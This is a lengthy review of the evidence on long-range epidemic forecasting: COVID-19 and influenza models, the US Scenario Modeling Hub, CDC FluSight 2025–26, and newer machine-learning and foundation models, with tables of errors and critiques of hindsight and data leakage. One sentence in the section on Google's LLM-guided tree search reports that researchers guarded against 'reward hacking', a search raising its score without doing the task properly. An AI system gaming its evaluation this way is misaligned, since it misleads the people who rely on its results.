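| Weeks 1–8 | 26% | 38% | 39% | 48% |
| Weeks 9–16 | 4% | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| Weeks 17–26 | 1% | 16% | 1% | 16% |
| Total over 26 weeks | 7% | 33% | 9% | 36% |

Long-range forecasts improved a lot, but the original model was almost useless at that range. Even with all three changes, 84% of the forecasts for weeks 17 to 26 were off by more than 25%.

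The retrospective forecasts also used information that would not be available in real time. Yang and Shaman supplied the actual data on people's movements and vaccination during the forecast period, as well as estimates of how many infections were detected and how deadly infection was. Those estimates came partly from the cases and deaths being forecast. Both versions of the model used this information, so it does not explain why one did better. Accuracy in real time would probably be lower, as Yang and Shaman acknowledge.

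Hindsight may also have exaggerated the improvement. Yang and Shaman based the variant rules on earlier variant waves and then tested the rules on those same waves. They also chose the seasonality settings that worked best in each state.

Their forecast of 2 October 2022, which covered the following six months, is better evidence because they made it in real time. The 50% intervals for total cases contained the reported number in all ten states, and the 95% intervals contained both cases and deaths in all ten. Weekly deaths were higher than predicted in half the states.

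The 50% intervals were right for all ten states, which suggests that they may have been too wide. In Massachusetts, for example, the 50% interval for the share of people infected ran from 15% to 47%. But the states shared the same winter and much the same variants, so all ten intervals could have been right by luck, and one winter is too little evidence to tell which explanation is correct.

### A year ahead in the United Kingdom

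The longest forecasts with a published record of accuracy come from a "dynamic causal model" of the British epidemic. *Dynamic causal modelling of COVID-19 and its mitigations* (Friston, Flandin and Razi, 2022) describes the approach, which places a conventional epidemic model inside a larger model of how people behave. In the British version, people are less likely to leave home when infections are common. The researchers revise the model's structure as new data arrive, keeping the version that best balances accuracy against complexity.

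In *Dynamic causal models in infectious disease epidemiology*, Bowie and Friston (2025) tested the model retrospectively from four starting dates. The table gives the percentage deviations they published.

| Origin | Cases, 3 months | Cases, 6 months | Cases, 12 months | Deaths, 12 months | Hospital admissions, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 3.9% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
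| October 2021 | 12.8% | 39.0% | 50.3% | 14.5% | 31.1% |
| October 2022 | 0.0% | −27.3% | −63.5% | −11.7% | −57.3% |
| October 2023 | 13.9% | 14.0% | 14.2% | 17.1% | 28.8% |

By the paper's formula, a minus sign means that the forecast was too low, but the text describes the October 2022 forecast as too high. The text is almost certainly right. Bowie and Friston describe the deviations as cumulative from the start of the epidemic. The forecast total matched the actual total after three months, and a running total cannot fall. The forecast could therefore have ended up 63.5% too low only if the actual total had nearly tripled over the next nine months, but it barely rose. The signs seem to be reversed, which would make the October 2021 forecast too low and the October 2022 forecast too high.

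The 14% error from October 2023 is also hard to interpret. It was almost the same at three, six and 12 months, so nearly all of it must have been there from the beginning. By that October, Britain had counted almost 25 million cases, and another year of low counts could hardly change the percentage error.

Earlier cases cannot explain the 5% error of the forecast starting in October 2020 in the same way, because about 94% of the cases counted by October 2021 came after that starting point. Bowie and Friston attribute the accuracy to the absence of highly transmissible variants in the early phase. However, the forecast period included the Alpha and Delta waves and most of the vaccination campaign, none of which could have been foreseen from data up to September 2020.

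Hindsight is a more likely explanation. Bowie and Friston fitted the parameters only to data from before each origin, but they used the model structure they had settled on by November 2023. They had chosen that structure because it explained the whole epidemic, including the years being forecast, and they acknowledge that this might explain the high accuracy. They also compare their 3.1% error for deaths at three months with an average of 32% for the models that Friedman and colleagues studied, which made their forecasts in 2020 without that hindsight. Bowie and Friston warn readers not to make too much of the comparison.

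The projections Bowie and Friston made during the epidemic were much less accurate. In *A 12-month projection to September 2022 of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2022), they reported that their October 2021 projection was 20% too low for deaths. That figure compares totals since the start of the epidemic, so the next table subtracts the count already reached when the projection began. It also shows the previous year's count for comparison.

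| Year to October | New count | Previous year | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Confirmed cases | 7.2 million | 8.4 million | 14.6 million |
| 2022 | Deaths | 94,000 | 6,200 | 41,800 |
| 2023 | Confirmed cases | 14.6 million | 30.2 million | 2.5 million |
| 2023 | Deaths | 41,800 | 121,500 | 51,800 |
| 2024 | Confirmed cases | 2.5 million | 524,000 | 241,000 |

(The actual numbers for 2023 are probably too high, because the totals for October 2022 and October 2023 come from different sources.)

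The projected number of new deaths for the year to October 2022 was 85% too low. Omicron arrived a few weeks after the forecast began, and Britain dropped its remaining restrictions. Repeating the previous year's count would have come closer than the model for both cases and deaths in the year to October 2023, but not in the other three rows of the table.

The next projection was instead too high. Bowie and Friston (2023), in *Using a Dynamic Causal Model to validate previous predictions*, predicted a wave three times as large as the previous year's and warned that even this could be an underestimate. Their figures imply about 308 million infections in 12 months in a country of 67 million people. That is more than four infections per person, which should have raised doubts about the projection. The large winter wave did not come, and Bowie and Friston (2024), in *A follow up report validating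 long term predictions of the COVID-19 epidemic*, suggest that immunity lasted longer, new variants were less infectious and people went out less than the model had assumed.

The projection for October 2023 to September 2024 was the best of the three, but confirmed cases were only 46% of the number predicted. Free tests had mostly ended in April 2022, and many people had stopped testing or reporting their results, so by then the confirmed count was a poor measure of infections.

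The projection was more accurate for outcomes that depend less on testing habits. The projected winter peak was 494 infections per 100,000 people on 29 December, compared with 538 on 19 December in an estimate based on a national infection survey. Projected hospital admissions for the year were 22% too high. The projected 14,940 registered deaths involving COVID-19 were 7% above the actual 14,023, although the paper's text gives the error as about 20%.

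The result for deaths depended heavily on the assumed effectiveness of contact tracing, which Bowie and Friston had lowered from 0.29 to 0.25 from the start of the forecast period. Without that change, the model would have predicted 9,857 deaths, which is 30% too low, and 364,000 cases, which is closer to the actual number. A close match is weak evidence that the model is reliable when such a small adjustment changes the predicted deaths for the year by half.

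### What the better methods have in common

The more successful models include a mechanism that stops the epidemic from growing or shrinking for too long. In SEIRb and IHME's model, this mechanism is the reaction to deaths. Yang and Shaman's deflation has a similar effect on extreme paths, though it does not describe behaviour.

But the British model included behaviour and still failed badly in October 2022, when it predicted the enormous wave. People's reactions change as they become immune, tired of restrictions or less afraid of the disease, so a response estimated in one year may not hold in the next. The forecasts in the SEIRb test all started within a period of less than a year, which is too short to show how quickly reactions change.

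Yang and Shaman made their successful forecast in the same month as Bowie and Friston, but assumed only small changes in the virus and in immunity, whereas Bowie and Friston's model continued the rapid spread of the preceding year. This is only weak evidence for cautious assumptions about variants, because the two forecasts covered different countries and horizons. The same assumptions would have led to large errors a year earlier, just before Omicron.

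The choice of outcome also matters. Ramazi and colleagues had a MAPE of 14% for deaths five weeks ahead and 27% for cases. In Britain, the same projection came much closer for hospital admissions than for confirmed cases. Forecasting confirmed cases a year ahead requires predicting how many people will still get tested, which none of these models could do well.

None of the year-ahead evidence comes from a model that stayed unchanged while several years of outcomes came in. Bowie and Friston kept revising theirs, so even their real-time record does not show how accurate the latest version is. Few other epidemiologists have used their method, and nobody can yet know whether a structure chosen for COVID-19 would suit the next pandemic. Yang and Shaman's complete method has been scored in real time for one winter, and SEIRb for none. A convincing test would require freezing each model's code,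 publishing a forecast every month for several years, and checking whether those forecasts predicted new cases, admissions and deaths better than a forecast that repeats the previous year.

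## Do scenario projections stay reliable for longer than forecasts?

Scenario projections can extend further ahead than forecasts because modelers assume some of the things a forecaster would have to predict, such as how many people will get vaccinated. The largest set, from the United States, stayed fairly reliable for several months when the assumptions were roughly right. But before Omicron, a new variant nearly always made the assumptions wrong within half a year.

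### How the Scenario Modeling Hub works

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub started in December 2020 as a longer-range counterpart to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it ran 16 rounds of projections and released 14 of them. Of the two unreleased rounds, one was for practice and the other was out of date before it could be released because Omicron had emerged.

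In almost every round, the organisers chose two uncertain drivers of the epidemic and two values for each, which gave four scenarios. The Round 12 scenarios, from January 2022, assumed that Omicron raised the risk of infection for people with earlier immunity by either 50% or 80%, and lowered the risk of hospital admission and death by either 30% or 70% compared with Delta.

Four to nine teams, most using compartment models, then projected weekly cases, admissions and deaths under all four scenarios. The projections covered 12 to 52 weeks, most often 26.

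The hub combines the teams' results with a linear opinion pool, which averages probabilities. If one model gives a 20% chance that weekly admissions will stay below 30,000 and another gives 60%, the pool gives 40%. The Forecast Hub's ensemble instead took the median of the models' values at each percentile.

The two methods differ most when models disagree. Suppose one model gives equal probability to every number of admissions from 10,000 to 20,000, and another to every number from 40,000 to 50,000. The pool's 95% interval runs from 10,500 to 49,500. The median method's interval runs from 25,250 to 34,750, a range to which neither model gives any probability.

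The median method makes sense if the models are imperfect estimates of the same thing. The hub's organisers thought their models represented different hypotheses about the epidemic, so they wanted to keep the disagreement between them. From Round 4, their main ensemble left out the highest and lowest probability at each value before averaging, which makes the intervals somewhat narrower.

### How long the assumptions lasted

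Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, compared projections from the hub's 14 public rounds with what happened. They counted a round's assumptions as overturned once a variant missing from its scenarios made up more than half of US infections. This happened in seven of the eight rounds released before Omicron and in none of the six later rounds.

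Howerton and colleagues write that such variants emerged an average of 22 weeks into the projection period, with a median of 16. These figures overstate how long the assumptions held. According to a caption quoted in the article's published *Peer Review File*, the average covers all 14 rounds, so a 52-week round that no variant overturned counts as 52 weeks.

In the first four rounds, the assumptions lasted 13, 22, 16 and 13 weeks. The seven overturned rounds were each 26 weeks long, and their assumptions no longer held for 79 of those weeks in total, so they lasted about 15 weeks on average. This average overstates how long they held, because a variant changes the growth rate well before it reaches half of all infections. The scenarios were also about five weeks old, on average, when the hub released the projections.

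No variant invalidated the later rounds, partly because the hub changed its assumptions about variants. Rounds 13 to 15 included hypothetical variants that could evade immunity, and Round 16 used broad categories of variants. Howerton and colleagues had no data to check these assumptions against, so they treated them all as realistic. Counting Round 13 as valid for 52 weeks is therefore a judgement.

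For 14 of the 19 assumptions about drivers that could be checked, the true value fell between the two assumed values. This is more likely when the assumed values are far apart. Actual vaccination stayed between the two assumed levels in every week of Round 2, but in only 12% of weeks in Round 4, where the levels were closer together.

A projection can be wrong even when its scenario's assumptions are accurate, because a scenario fixes only a few drivers and the models still have to predict the rest. Rounds 6 and 7 assumed a range for Delta's transmissibility that contained most later estimates, but even their pessimistic scenarios projected too few cases, admissions and deaths (Bay, St-Onge and colleagues, 2024, *Ensemble2*). Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded faster than expected, that Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and that people changed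 their behaviour during the lull in early summer.

### Separating wrong assumptions from wrong models

Howerton and colleagues scored the projections on "plausible scenario-weeks", when the assumptions were closest to reality, to separate the models' own errors from the effect of wrong assumptions. The 14 rounds covered 400 weeks. Excluding the weeks after an unanticipated variant took over left 321, and 29 of these fell after the data ended in March 2023.

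For each of the remaining 292 weeks, the researchers kept the scenario whose vaccination levels and variant properties best matched later evidence. In half the rounds, they could not choose between two scenarios and kept both. They did not select scenarios by how well the projected counts matched the observed ones, because that would have made the test circular.

| Outcome | Coverage of ensemble's 95% intervals | Coverage of median individual model | Ensemble's WIS relative to no change | Ensemble's WIS relative to four-week forecasts |
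|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Admissions | 80% | 42% | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% | 0.42 | 2.04 |

The 79% coverage applies to the most plausible scenarios before a new variant emerged, according to the abstract of the preprint, *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* (2023). The figures for individual models come from the same comparison, so they presumably cover the same weeks. The article's phrase "across all locations and rounds" could be misread as including every week.

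Even under these favourable conditions, the ensemble's intervals missed about four times as many outcomes as they should have. The Forecast Hub's intervals for cases also contained slightly less than 80% of outcomes three to four weeks ahead. By this measure, scenario projections spanning several months were about as reliable as one-month case forecasts when their assumptions held. They were less reliable than four-week death forecasts, whose intervals contained 88% of outcomes.

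The projections did worse than four-week forecasts on the weighted interval score (WIS). This does not show which method works further ahead, because the four-week forecast for the 20th week of a projection used 16 more weeks of data than the projection did. A fair test would need forecasts made on the same day as the projections for the same distant dates, and the study had none.

The comparison with the no-change forecast is fairer, since it and the ensemble start from about the same data. However, the no-change forecast's intervals were designed for four weeks ahead and did not widen after that. They were probably too narrow for a date six months away, which made the forecast easier to beat. The ensemble's advantage also varied greatly. In its worst round for cases, it did worse than the no-change forecast, with a WIS more than three times as high.

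These averages combine all horizons. Results for individual rounds give a rough idea of how far ahead the projections worked.

| Rounds | Main subject | Weeks scored per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Vaccine supply and restrictions | 13–22 | Average scores; Round 3 missed the rise of the Alpha wave, and Round 4 projected too large and long a wave |
| 6–7 | Delta | Up to 26 | Worst scores of any period |
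| 11–12 | Omicron | 12 | Weekly counts and trends captured particularly well |
| 13 | Fading immunity, hypothetical variant | 51 | Poor, and quickly worse further ahead |
| 14–16 | Boosters and immune escape | 18–41 | Good scores; later waves roughly the right size, but less accurate in timing |

Reliability didn't depend on the horizon alone. Two of the last three rounds stayed reliable for more than 30 weeks, while the Delta rounds failed within 26 weeks. Early data from South Africa helped the Omicron rounds, which also covered only three months, when people's behaviour was fairly stable.

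The ensemble was poor at predicting when counts would rise. Its median correctly classified the trend as rising, flat or falling in 43% of plausible scenario-weeks, the same share as for the four-week forecasts, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. When counts rose, the median showed a rise only 24% of the time, a fall 23% of the time and a flat trend otherwise. Pooling may explain some of this, because the median can be flat when models disagree about a wave's timing.

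### Does hindsight flatter the projections?

Howerton and colleagues concede that choosing scenarios afterwards may "tip the scales" in favour of the projections. Someone reading four scenarios in spring does not know which one will match what happens in the autumn.

Bay and colleagues tested how much it matters that nobody knows the right scenario in advance. In each of ten rounds, they merged the four scenarios into one projection by taking the median of the four values at each percentile. They then compared its WIS (lower is better) with that of the scenario that turned out to score best in that round. In the typical state and outcome, the merged projection's WIS ranged from 2% lower to 25% higher, depending on the round. In three rounds, the merged projection typically beat all four scenarios.

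Knowing the right scenario would therefore have helped only modestly. In Round 12, the merged 95% intervals contained 94% of outcomes without anyone having to choose a scenario. In the Delta rounds, the merged intervals were badly overconfident because all four projections were too low, and merging them could not correct that.

Bay and colleagues also compared the merged projections of deaths with two forecasts that used new data every week. The projections' typical WIS was 6% to 13% lower than that of a four-week no-change forecast, but 36% to 42% higher than that of the Forecast Hub's four-week ensemble. In their discussion, Bay and colleagues describe the merged projections as comparable or superior to both, but the death results do not support this for the ensemble.

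Leaving out the weeks after a new variant is a bigger problem, and Bay and colleagues left them out too. In Howerton and colleagues' study, removing those weeks improved the score or left it unchanged in 64 of 84 comparisons, though partly because it also removed the longest horizons. If the intervals contained 79% of outcomes in the four-fifths of weeks before a variant took over, and 40% afterwards, a user who relied on the whole projection would have had coverage of 71%. (The 40% is invented.)

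One of the article's reviewers, Daniel Sledge, asked whether projections mattered most exactly when a new variant arrived. The hub's team replied that its assumptions had held for 22 weeks on average, long enough to act on, and that its best rounds were about the Omicron variant. But those rounds began after Omicron had appeared, so while they are good evidence that the hub could project the effects of a known variant, they don't show that it could prepare anyone for an unknown one.

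The selection of scenarios was also imperfect. If it had isolated the models' own errors, the selected weeks and scenarios should have scored best, but they did so in only 24 of 42 combinations of round and outcome. Some projections were therefore accurate even though their scenario's assumptions were wrong.

### The two-year projections of June 2023

The hub's June 2023 projections covered 15 April 2023 to 15 April 2025. *Potential impact of annual vaccination with reformulated COVID-19 vaccines* (Jung, Loo and colleagues, 2024) describes six scenarios and the combined results of eight teams. Each scenario assumed that the virus would evade existing immunity at a rate of 20% or 50% a year, and that health authorities would recommend an annual vaccine for everyone eligible, for people aged 65 and over, or for nobody.

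Jung and colleagues consider the 50% rate with vaccines for everyone the closest to what happened. The table compares that scenario with the outcome.

| | Median projection | 90% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak weekly admissions, first year | 35,000 | 15,000–91,000 | About 36,000 |
| Date of first-year peak | 10 December 2023 | 8 October–18 February | Week ending 6 January 2024 |
| Date of second-year peak | 8 December 2024 | 9 June–19 February | Mid- to late August 2024 |

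The first-year outcome combines two Becker's Hospital Review reports of CDC data. *COVID admissions jump 20% as JN.1 spreads* gives nearly 35,000 admissions for the last week of December. *COVID, flu admissions fall* describes a drop of almost 10%, to just over 32,000, in the second week of January after nine weeks of increases, so the peak was in the week between.

The projected size was close for a peak almost nine months after the start, and the date was about four weeks early. But the interval was wide enough to include peaks less than half as high and more than twice as high. The scenario also assumed that 65% of people aged 65 and over would get the new vaccine, but only about 39% did. The projected peak with no vaccine recommendation was 42,000, so the actual peak fell between the two scenarios, as did the actual uptake.

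A new variant, JN.1, rose from 21% of US cases in early December 2023 to 62% about a month later. In the hub's early rounds, a takeover like this would have invalidated the assumptions. These scenarios assumed that the virus would keep evolving but did not specify a variant, so JN.1 did not contradict them. Broad assumptions stay valid for longer, but they give less information about when the next wave will come.

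The projections for the second year were less accurate. The largest wave came in summer, more than three months before the projected date, though still inside the very wide interval. Its size is hard to check because fewer than 75% of US hospitals reported admissions between May and November 2024. The projection of 89,000 deaths (64,000 to 182,000) was probably too high. A year later, the hub projected only 54,000 for nearly the same 12 months, assuming the same rate of immune escape and the same vaccine recommendation.

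### Later seasons and other diseases

That later round, which the hub released in June 2024, also got the timing wrong. All six of its scenarios put the main peak of admissions between December and mid-January. In *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025*, Loo, Jung and colleagues (2025) used deaths and state hospital data to show that the August wave was larger than the winter one. They think this was partly because the variant that spread in summer was much better at evading immunity than the winter variant. Every scenario had assumed a steady rate of immune escape all year.

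The ensemble's 95% intervals contained close to 95% of weekly death counts, even though it projected the main wave for the wrong season.

Loo and colleagues argue that such a mismatch does not undermine the projections, because they are meant to compare vaccination policies, not to forecast. This is reasonable when reality departs from one scenario and resembles another. It is less convincing when all six scenarios share the assumption that failed, since a planner could not have found the summer wave in any of them.

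There is less evidence for influenza. *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States* reports that the first round of a sister hub for influenza, in September 2022, used scenarios that varied vaccine protection and existing immunity. The results suggested that the coming season would bring more hospital admissions than recent ones. In *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024*, Bi, Bandekar and colleagues (2025) projected changes in combined admissions for the three diseases ranging from a 31% fall to a 55% rise. They captured the combined peak but missed COVID-19's several waves. In Europe, Sherratt and colleagues mainly studied how to combine and summarise projections for Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, so their work gives no comparable record of accuracy.

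### Planning without knowing the right scenario

The uncertainty within each scenario can be much larger than the differences between scenarios, so not knowing which one is right may matter less than it seems. In the June 2023 projections, the six median peaks for the first winter ranged from 26,000 to 42,000 weekly admissions, while the closest scenario had an interval of 15,000 to 91,000. A hospital manager could have planned for the whole range without picking a scenario, but would also have needed to watch for new variants and stop relying on the projection if one invalidated its assumptions.

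A health authority choosing between policies needs to know how much the outcomes differ between scenarios. Assuming the 50% rate of immune escape, Jung and colleagues projected that vaccinating everyone eligible would prevent 431,000 admissions over two years, compared with making no recommendation. Such a difference can be more accurate than either total, because an error that shifts both totals by the same amount cancels out.

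Nobody can directly check the projected difference between two policies, though, because only one is carried out. Some errors also do not cancel when the two projections are compared. Jung and colleagues expect their estimate to be somewhat too high because fewer people got vaccinated than they assumed. Loo and colleagues note that a large summer wave leaves many people immune before the new vaccine arrives in September. A projection that misses the wave can therefore overstate the benefit of vaccination, even if it gets the year's total about right.

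## Do newer machine-learning models forecast further ahead?

A new model can be more accurate than its rivals at four weeks without being useful much further ahead. Suppose an existing model's weighted interval score (WIS) rises from 100 at one week to 200 at four and keeps rising at the same rate, and 200 is the most a hospital can tolerate. A new model that scores 11% lower at every horizon reaches 200 only about five days later. To stay within the limit for eight weeks, it would have to score 40% lower.

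The neural networks behind the failed projections of 2020–21 were trained on only months of COVID-19 data. Several newer models are trained on many diseases, decades of records or simulated epidemics, and one of them won last winter's largest real-time forecasting contest. But that contest only covered forecasts up to four weeks ahead, and studies of longer-range forecasts tested their models on past data.

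### The 2025–26 influenza season

CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers weekly forecasts of influenza hospital admissions that 34 teams submitted between November 2025 and May 2026. Of their 53 models, 39 had enough forecasts to qualify. CDC's ensemble ranked seventh and was one of only 12 models that consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction.

Flu hospital admissions began to rise in mid-November 2025 and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. The ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals missed both the late-December rise and the mid-January fall. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) gave a range of 5,400 to 26,800 for what became the peak week, which was only two weeks after the week of the forecast. The actual number was at least 49% above the upper limit.

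The ranges were also very wide after the peak. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026) forecast 18,100 to 64,300 admissions for the week ending 24 January, a range that included a second, much higher peak. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 14, 2026* (2026) forecast 7,800 to 43,400 for the week ending 31 January and described the trend as stable or uncertain.

Seventh place is a reasonable result for an ensemble. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2025) notes that CDC's influenza ensembles have often ranked below individual models, and that its COVID-19 ensemble beat the best single model by only 1%. The advantage of an ensemble is that forecasters don't have to know in advance which model will do best. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) compared ten seasons of forecasts and found that CDC's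 ensemble was among the top performers every year, while no single type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than machine learning before the pandemic, but neither was consistently better in more recent seasons.

### How Google's model won

Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google's model came first. The model is a collection of forecasting programs that a language model wrote. A system runs each program on past data and scores its forecasts. The language model then revises the more promising programs, and the process repeats. This is called a tree search because each program can branch into several new versions.

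*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that competed in 2025–26, an ensemble of several of these programs. The team found that measuring forecast errors on a logarithmic scale prevented "reward hacking", in which the search improves its score without doing the task properly. An automated judge also checked that programs meant to follow a particular scientific theory did so.

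The researchers submitted forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV before the outcomes were known, and their ensemble consistently matched or beat CDC's hub ensembles. The ensemble had little past RSV data to learn from. Google Research (2026) reported in April that the model was at or near the top of the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. Nicholas Reich, who runs those leaderboards, is a consultant on the project and co-wrote the study, but CDC did its own scoring for influenza.

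This is good evidence that the model was more accurate than its rivals at forecasting a few weeks ahead, but it covers only one season, and the best model often changes from year to year. Hines and colleagues also found that teams tended to do better the longer they had taken part. That makes a win in Google's first influenza season more impressive, although Reich had years of experience with these contests.

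Google's first-place rank does not show that its model can forecast further ahead. Google submitted forecasts only up to four weeks ahead, and the overall rank combines accuracy across those horizons. To show a longer useful range, Google's four-week forecasts would have to be about as accurate as the CDC ensemble's three-week forecasts, and a model could rank first without achieving that.

There is also reason to expect better short-term forecasts to extend the range only slightly. In the earlier random-walk example, with weekly steps of 0.05 and reporting noise of 0.2, a model that removed all of the noise would be as accurate at 4.7 weeks as the ordinary forecast is at four. The remaining error comes from future changes in growth, and a model can reduce it only if its data contain early signs of those changes.

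### An earlier result that came from corrected data

A year earlier, Google had reported beating CDC's ensemble in a retrospective test. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025) tested Google's system on COVID-19 admissions in the 2024–25 season. For each forecast period, the system selected a model using the preceding six weeks of data. Its forecasts had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the ensemble, an 11% improvement.

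*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) showed that nearly all of this improvement came from using revised data. The hub's teams had worked with the counts available at the time, while Google's retrospective model had the later, revised counts.

Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much the health authorities later revised the last available count. The table shows Google's WIS divided by the ensemble's, so a value below 1 means Google did better.

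| Later revision of the last count | Share of forecasts | Google's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The two were equally accurate where the count barely changed. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of the total difference, and the forecasts dated 28 December 2024, during the holidays, accounted for 28%. Bracher and Funk acknowledge that matching the ensemble was still a strong result for an automated system. They also accept the real-time results for 2025–26, which came from a substantially revised method.

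Many new forecasting methods report gains of about 11%, so the same mistake could account for many of those gains. Bracher and Funk say that retrospective studies using the hubs' archives regularly fail to reconstruct the data available at the time. They recommend testing new models in real time wherever possible.

### Pretrained models and the meaning of "long-term"

Chronos-2 and TimesFM are "foundation models" trained on very large collections of time series. They can forecast a new series without further training. This could help in a new epidemic, when there is too little data to train a neural network from scratch.

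*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two pretrained models, TimesFM and Chronos-2, with 13 others on 40 datasets covering eight diseases. The pretrained models had the lowest typical errors at every horizon. TimesFM did best at the longest horizon, with an average rank of 2.21 out of 15, and Chronos-2 did best at the shorter ones, though the differences between the two were not statistically significant. Their advantage over the other models was largest in "long-term" forecasting, but the study uses that term for very different distances ahead.

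| Frequency of the data | Datasets tested | "Long-term" horizon | Diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 18 | 30 days | COVID-19 |
| Weekly | 16 | 12 weeks | COVID-19, dengue, influenza, Zika, measles, chickenpox, chikungunya |
| Monthly | 5 | 24 months | Dengue, tuberculosis, chikungunya |

For most of the COVID-19 data, "long-term" means about a month. The two-year forecasts cover dengue in Brazil and the Philippines, chikungunya in Brazil, and tuberculosis in Japan and China. Panja and colleagues found that simpler machine-learning models were better suited to mosquito-borne diseases, which make up three of those five datasets. Tuberculosis case counts usually change slowly, so forecasting them well would be weak evidence that a model could forecast a new respiratory virus.

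The comparison forecast was also weak at these distances. It repeats the last observed value, so a two-year forecast of dengue made in the peak month predicts two years of peak cases. Repeating the count from the same month a year earlier would be much harder to beat. Panja and colleagues also trained the other models with mostly default settings, and they say tuning could have improved them.

The pretrained models may also have been trained on some of the test data. All 40 datasets are public and the latest ends in May 2024, while Chronos-2 dates from 2025. The main text of the study reports no check for overlap between the test data and the pretraining data. Even without exact overlap, training on Omicron cases in one country would help a model forecast the wave in a neighbouring country. This doesn't show that the models had an unfair advantage, but only a test on outcomes from after they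 were trained could rule it out.

Even without overlap, ranks and relative errors cannot show how far ahead a forecast is useful, because a model can rank first at 12 weeks when every model is badly wrong. The study scored only single-number forecasts, so it also cannot show whether the models' intervals would be reliable.

The choice of training data seems to matter for influenza. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) compared 17 neural models one to four weeks ahead. Pretraining on hospital admissions improved forecasts of flu-like illness, and combining the two kinds of data improved forecasts of admissions. This study also scored only single-number forecasts, and it was not an attempt to build a real-time system.

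### Learning from thousands of past outbreaks

*IDOBE* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign of a longer range. The researchers divided more than a century of records into 10,799 single-wave outbreaks of 13 diseases and tested 11 models' forecasts one to four weeks ahead. They trained the neural networks on 60% of the outbreaks, tuned them on another 20% and tested them on the rest. The statistical models had no such training and started afresh with each outbreak, sometimes with only eight weeks of data.

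The table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of five of the models. Exponential smoothing is a statistical method that gives more weight to recent observations. The multilayer perceptron is the simplest neural network in the study, and the transformer is a more complex one.

| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 67% | 95% | 130% | 166% |
| Exponential smoothing | 56% | 69% | 83% | 100% |
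| Multilayer perceptron | 65% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Temporal fusion transformer | 50% | 59% | 66% | 73% |
| LSTM | 68% | 72% | 77% | 82% |

By this measure, the simple network's four-week forecasts were about as accurate as the two-week forecasts from exponential smoothing. That would extend the forecasting range by about two weeks. The gain is plausible because a network trained on thousands of outbreaks can learn how long waves usually last, while a statistical model fitted to eight weeks of growth has no data on how growth ends.

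But the simple network's error was nearly flat partly because its one-week forecasts were poor. A forecaster who always predicted a typical wave, without looking closely at recent counts, would have a flat error too. An error of 68% is also large, and MAPE favours models that forecast too low. On a normalised version of the WIS, the simple network was again best at four weeks and nearly flat, rising only from 3.4 to 3.5, while ARIMA's score rose from 4.0 to 9.1. (The formula printed in the study penalises misses more heavily than the standard WIS, so these scores are useful only for comparing the 11 models with each other.)

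The advantage was also smallest before the peak, when forecasts are needed most. Exponential smoothing did best in that period, the transformer did best after the peak, and the simpler networks did fairly well in both. Continuing the recent trend works while an outbreak is growing but produces huge overestimates once cases start to fall. None of the 11 models simply repeated the last count, which is the baseline CDC uses, so the study doesn't show whether any of them would have beaten it.

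Adiga and colleagues probably made the task easier than real-time forecasting by how they prepared the data. They marked the start and end of each wave after the whole series was known, and dropped segments shorter than eight weeks or longer than a year. A network trained on the rest could learn that every rise is followed by a fall within a limited time. In a real epidemic, a plateau may last, or a new variant may start another wave before the first has ended. Adiga and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out such multi-wave patterns.

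They also assigned outbreaks to training and testing at random, so New York's Omicron wave could be in the training set and New Jersey's in the test set. Neighbouring segments of the same series also share some weeks, because the researchers extended each segment by four weeks at both ends. Although the networks had not seen the test outbreaks, many of these were probably very similar to outbreaks in the training set. A fairer test would train the networks only on outbreaks that ended before the test outbreaks began.

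### Building transmission into a neural network

Some researchers combine neural networks with the equations of a compartment model, hoping to keep long forecasts realistic. In a physics-informed neural network, the training penalises curves that break the equations as well as curves that miss the data. For the number of infected people in the SIR model, the quantity to minimise could be

average of (I − observed I)² + w × average of (dI/dt − βSI/N + γI)²

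The weight w determines how strictly the network must follow the equation. The penalty also applies to future dates, which have no observations, so the forecast cannot take a path that is inconsistent with the transmission model.

A hybrid model does not supply the future value of β. A network that holds β constant has the same problem as an ordinary SIR model, and one that learns how β changed during the past year still has to extrapolate that pattern. A hybrid can prevent impossible forecasts and make better use of scarce data, but it has no obvious way to predict lockdowns or new variants.

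Another approach is to train the network on simulated epidemics. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lessler, 2026) describes Influpaint, which represents an influenza season as an image, with weeks along one side, places along the other, and brighter points where there are more admissions. The model learns what whole seasons look like, then fills in the missing part of the current one. It worked best when 70% of the training seasons were simulated and 30% real.

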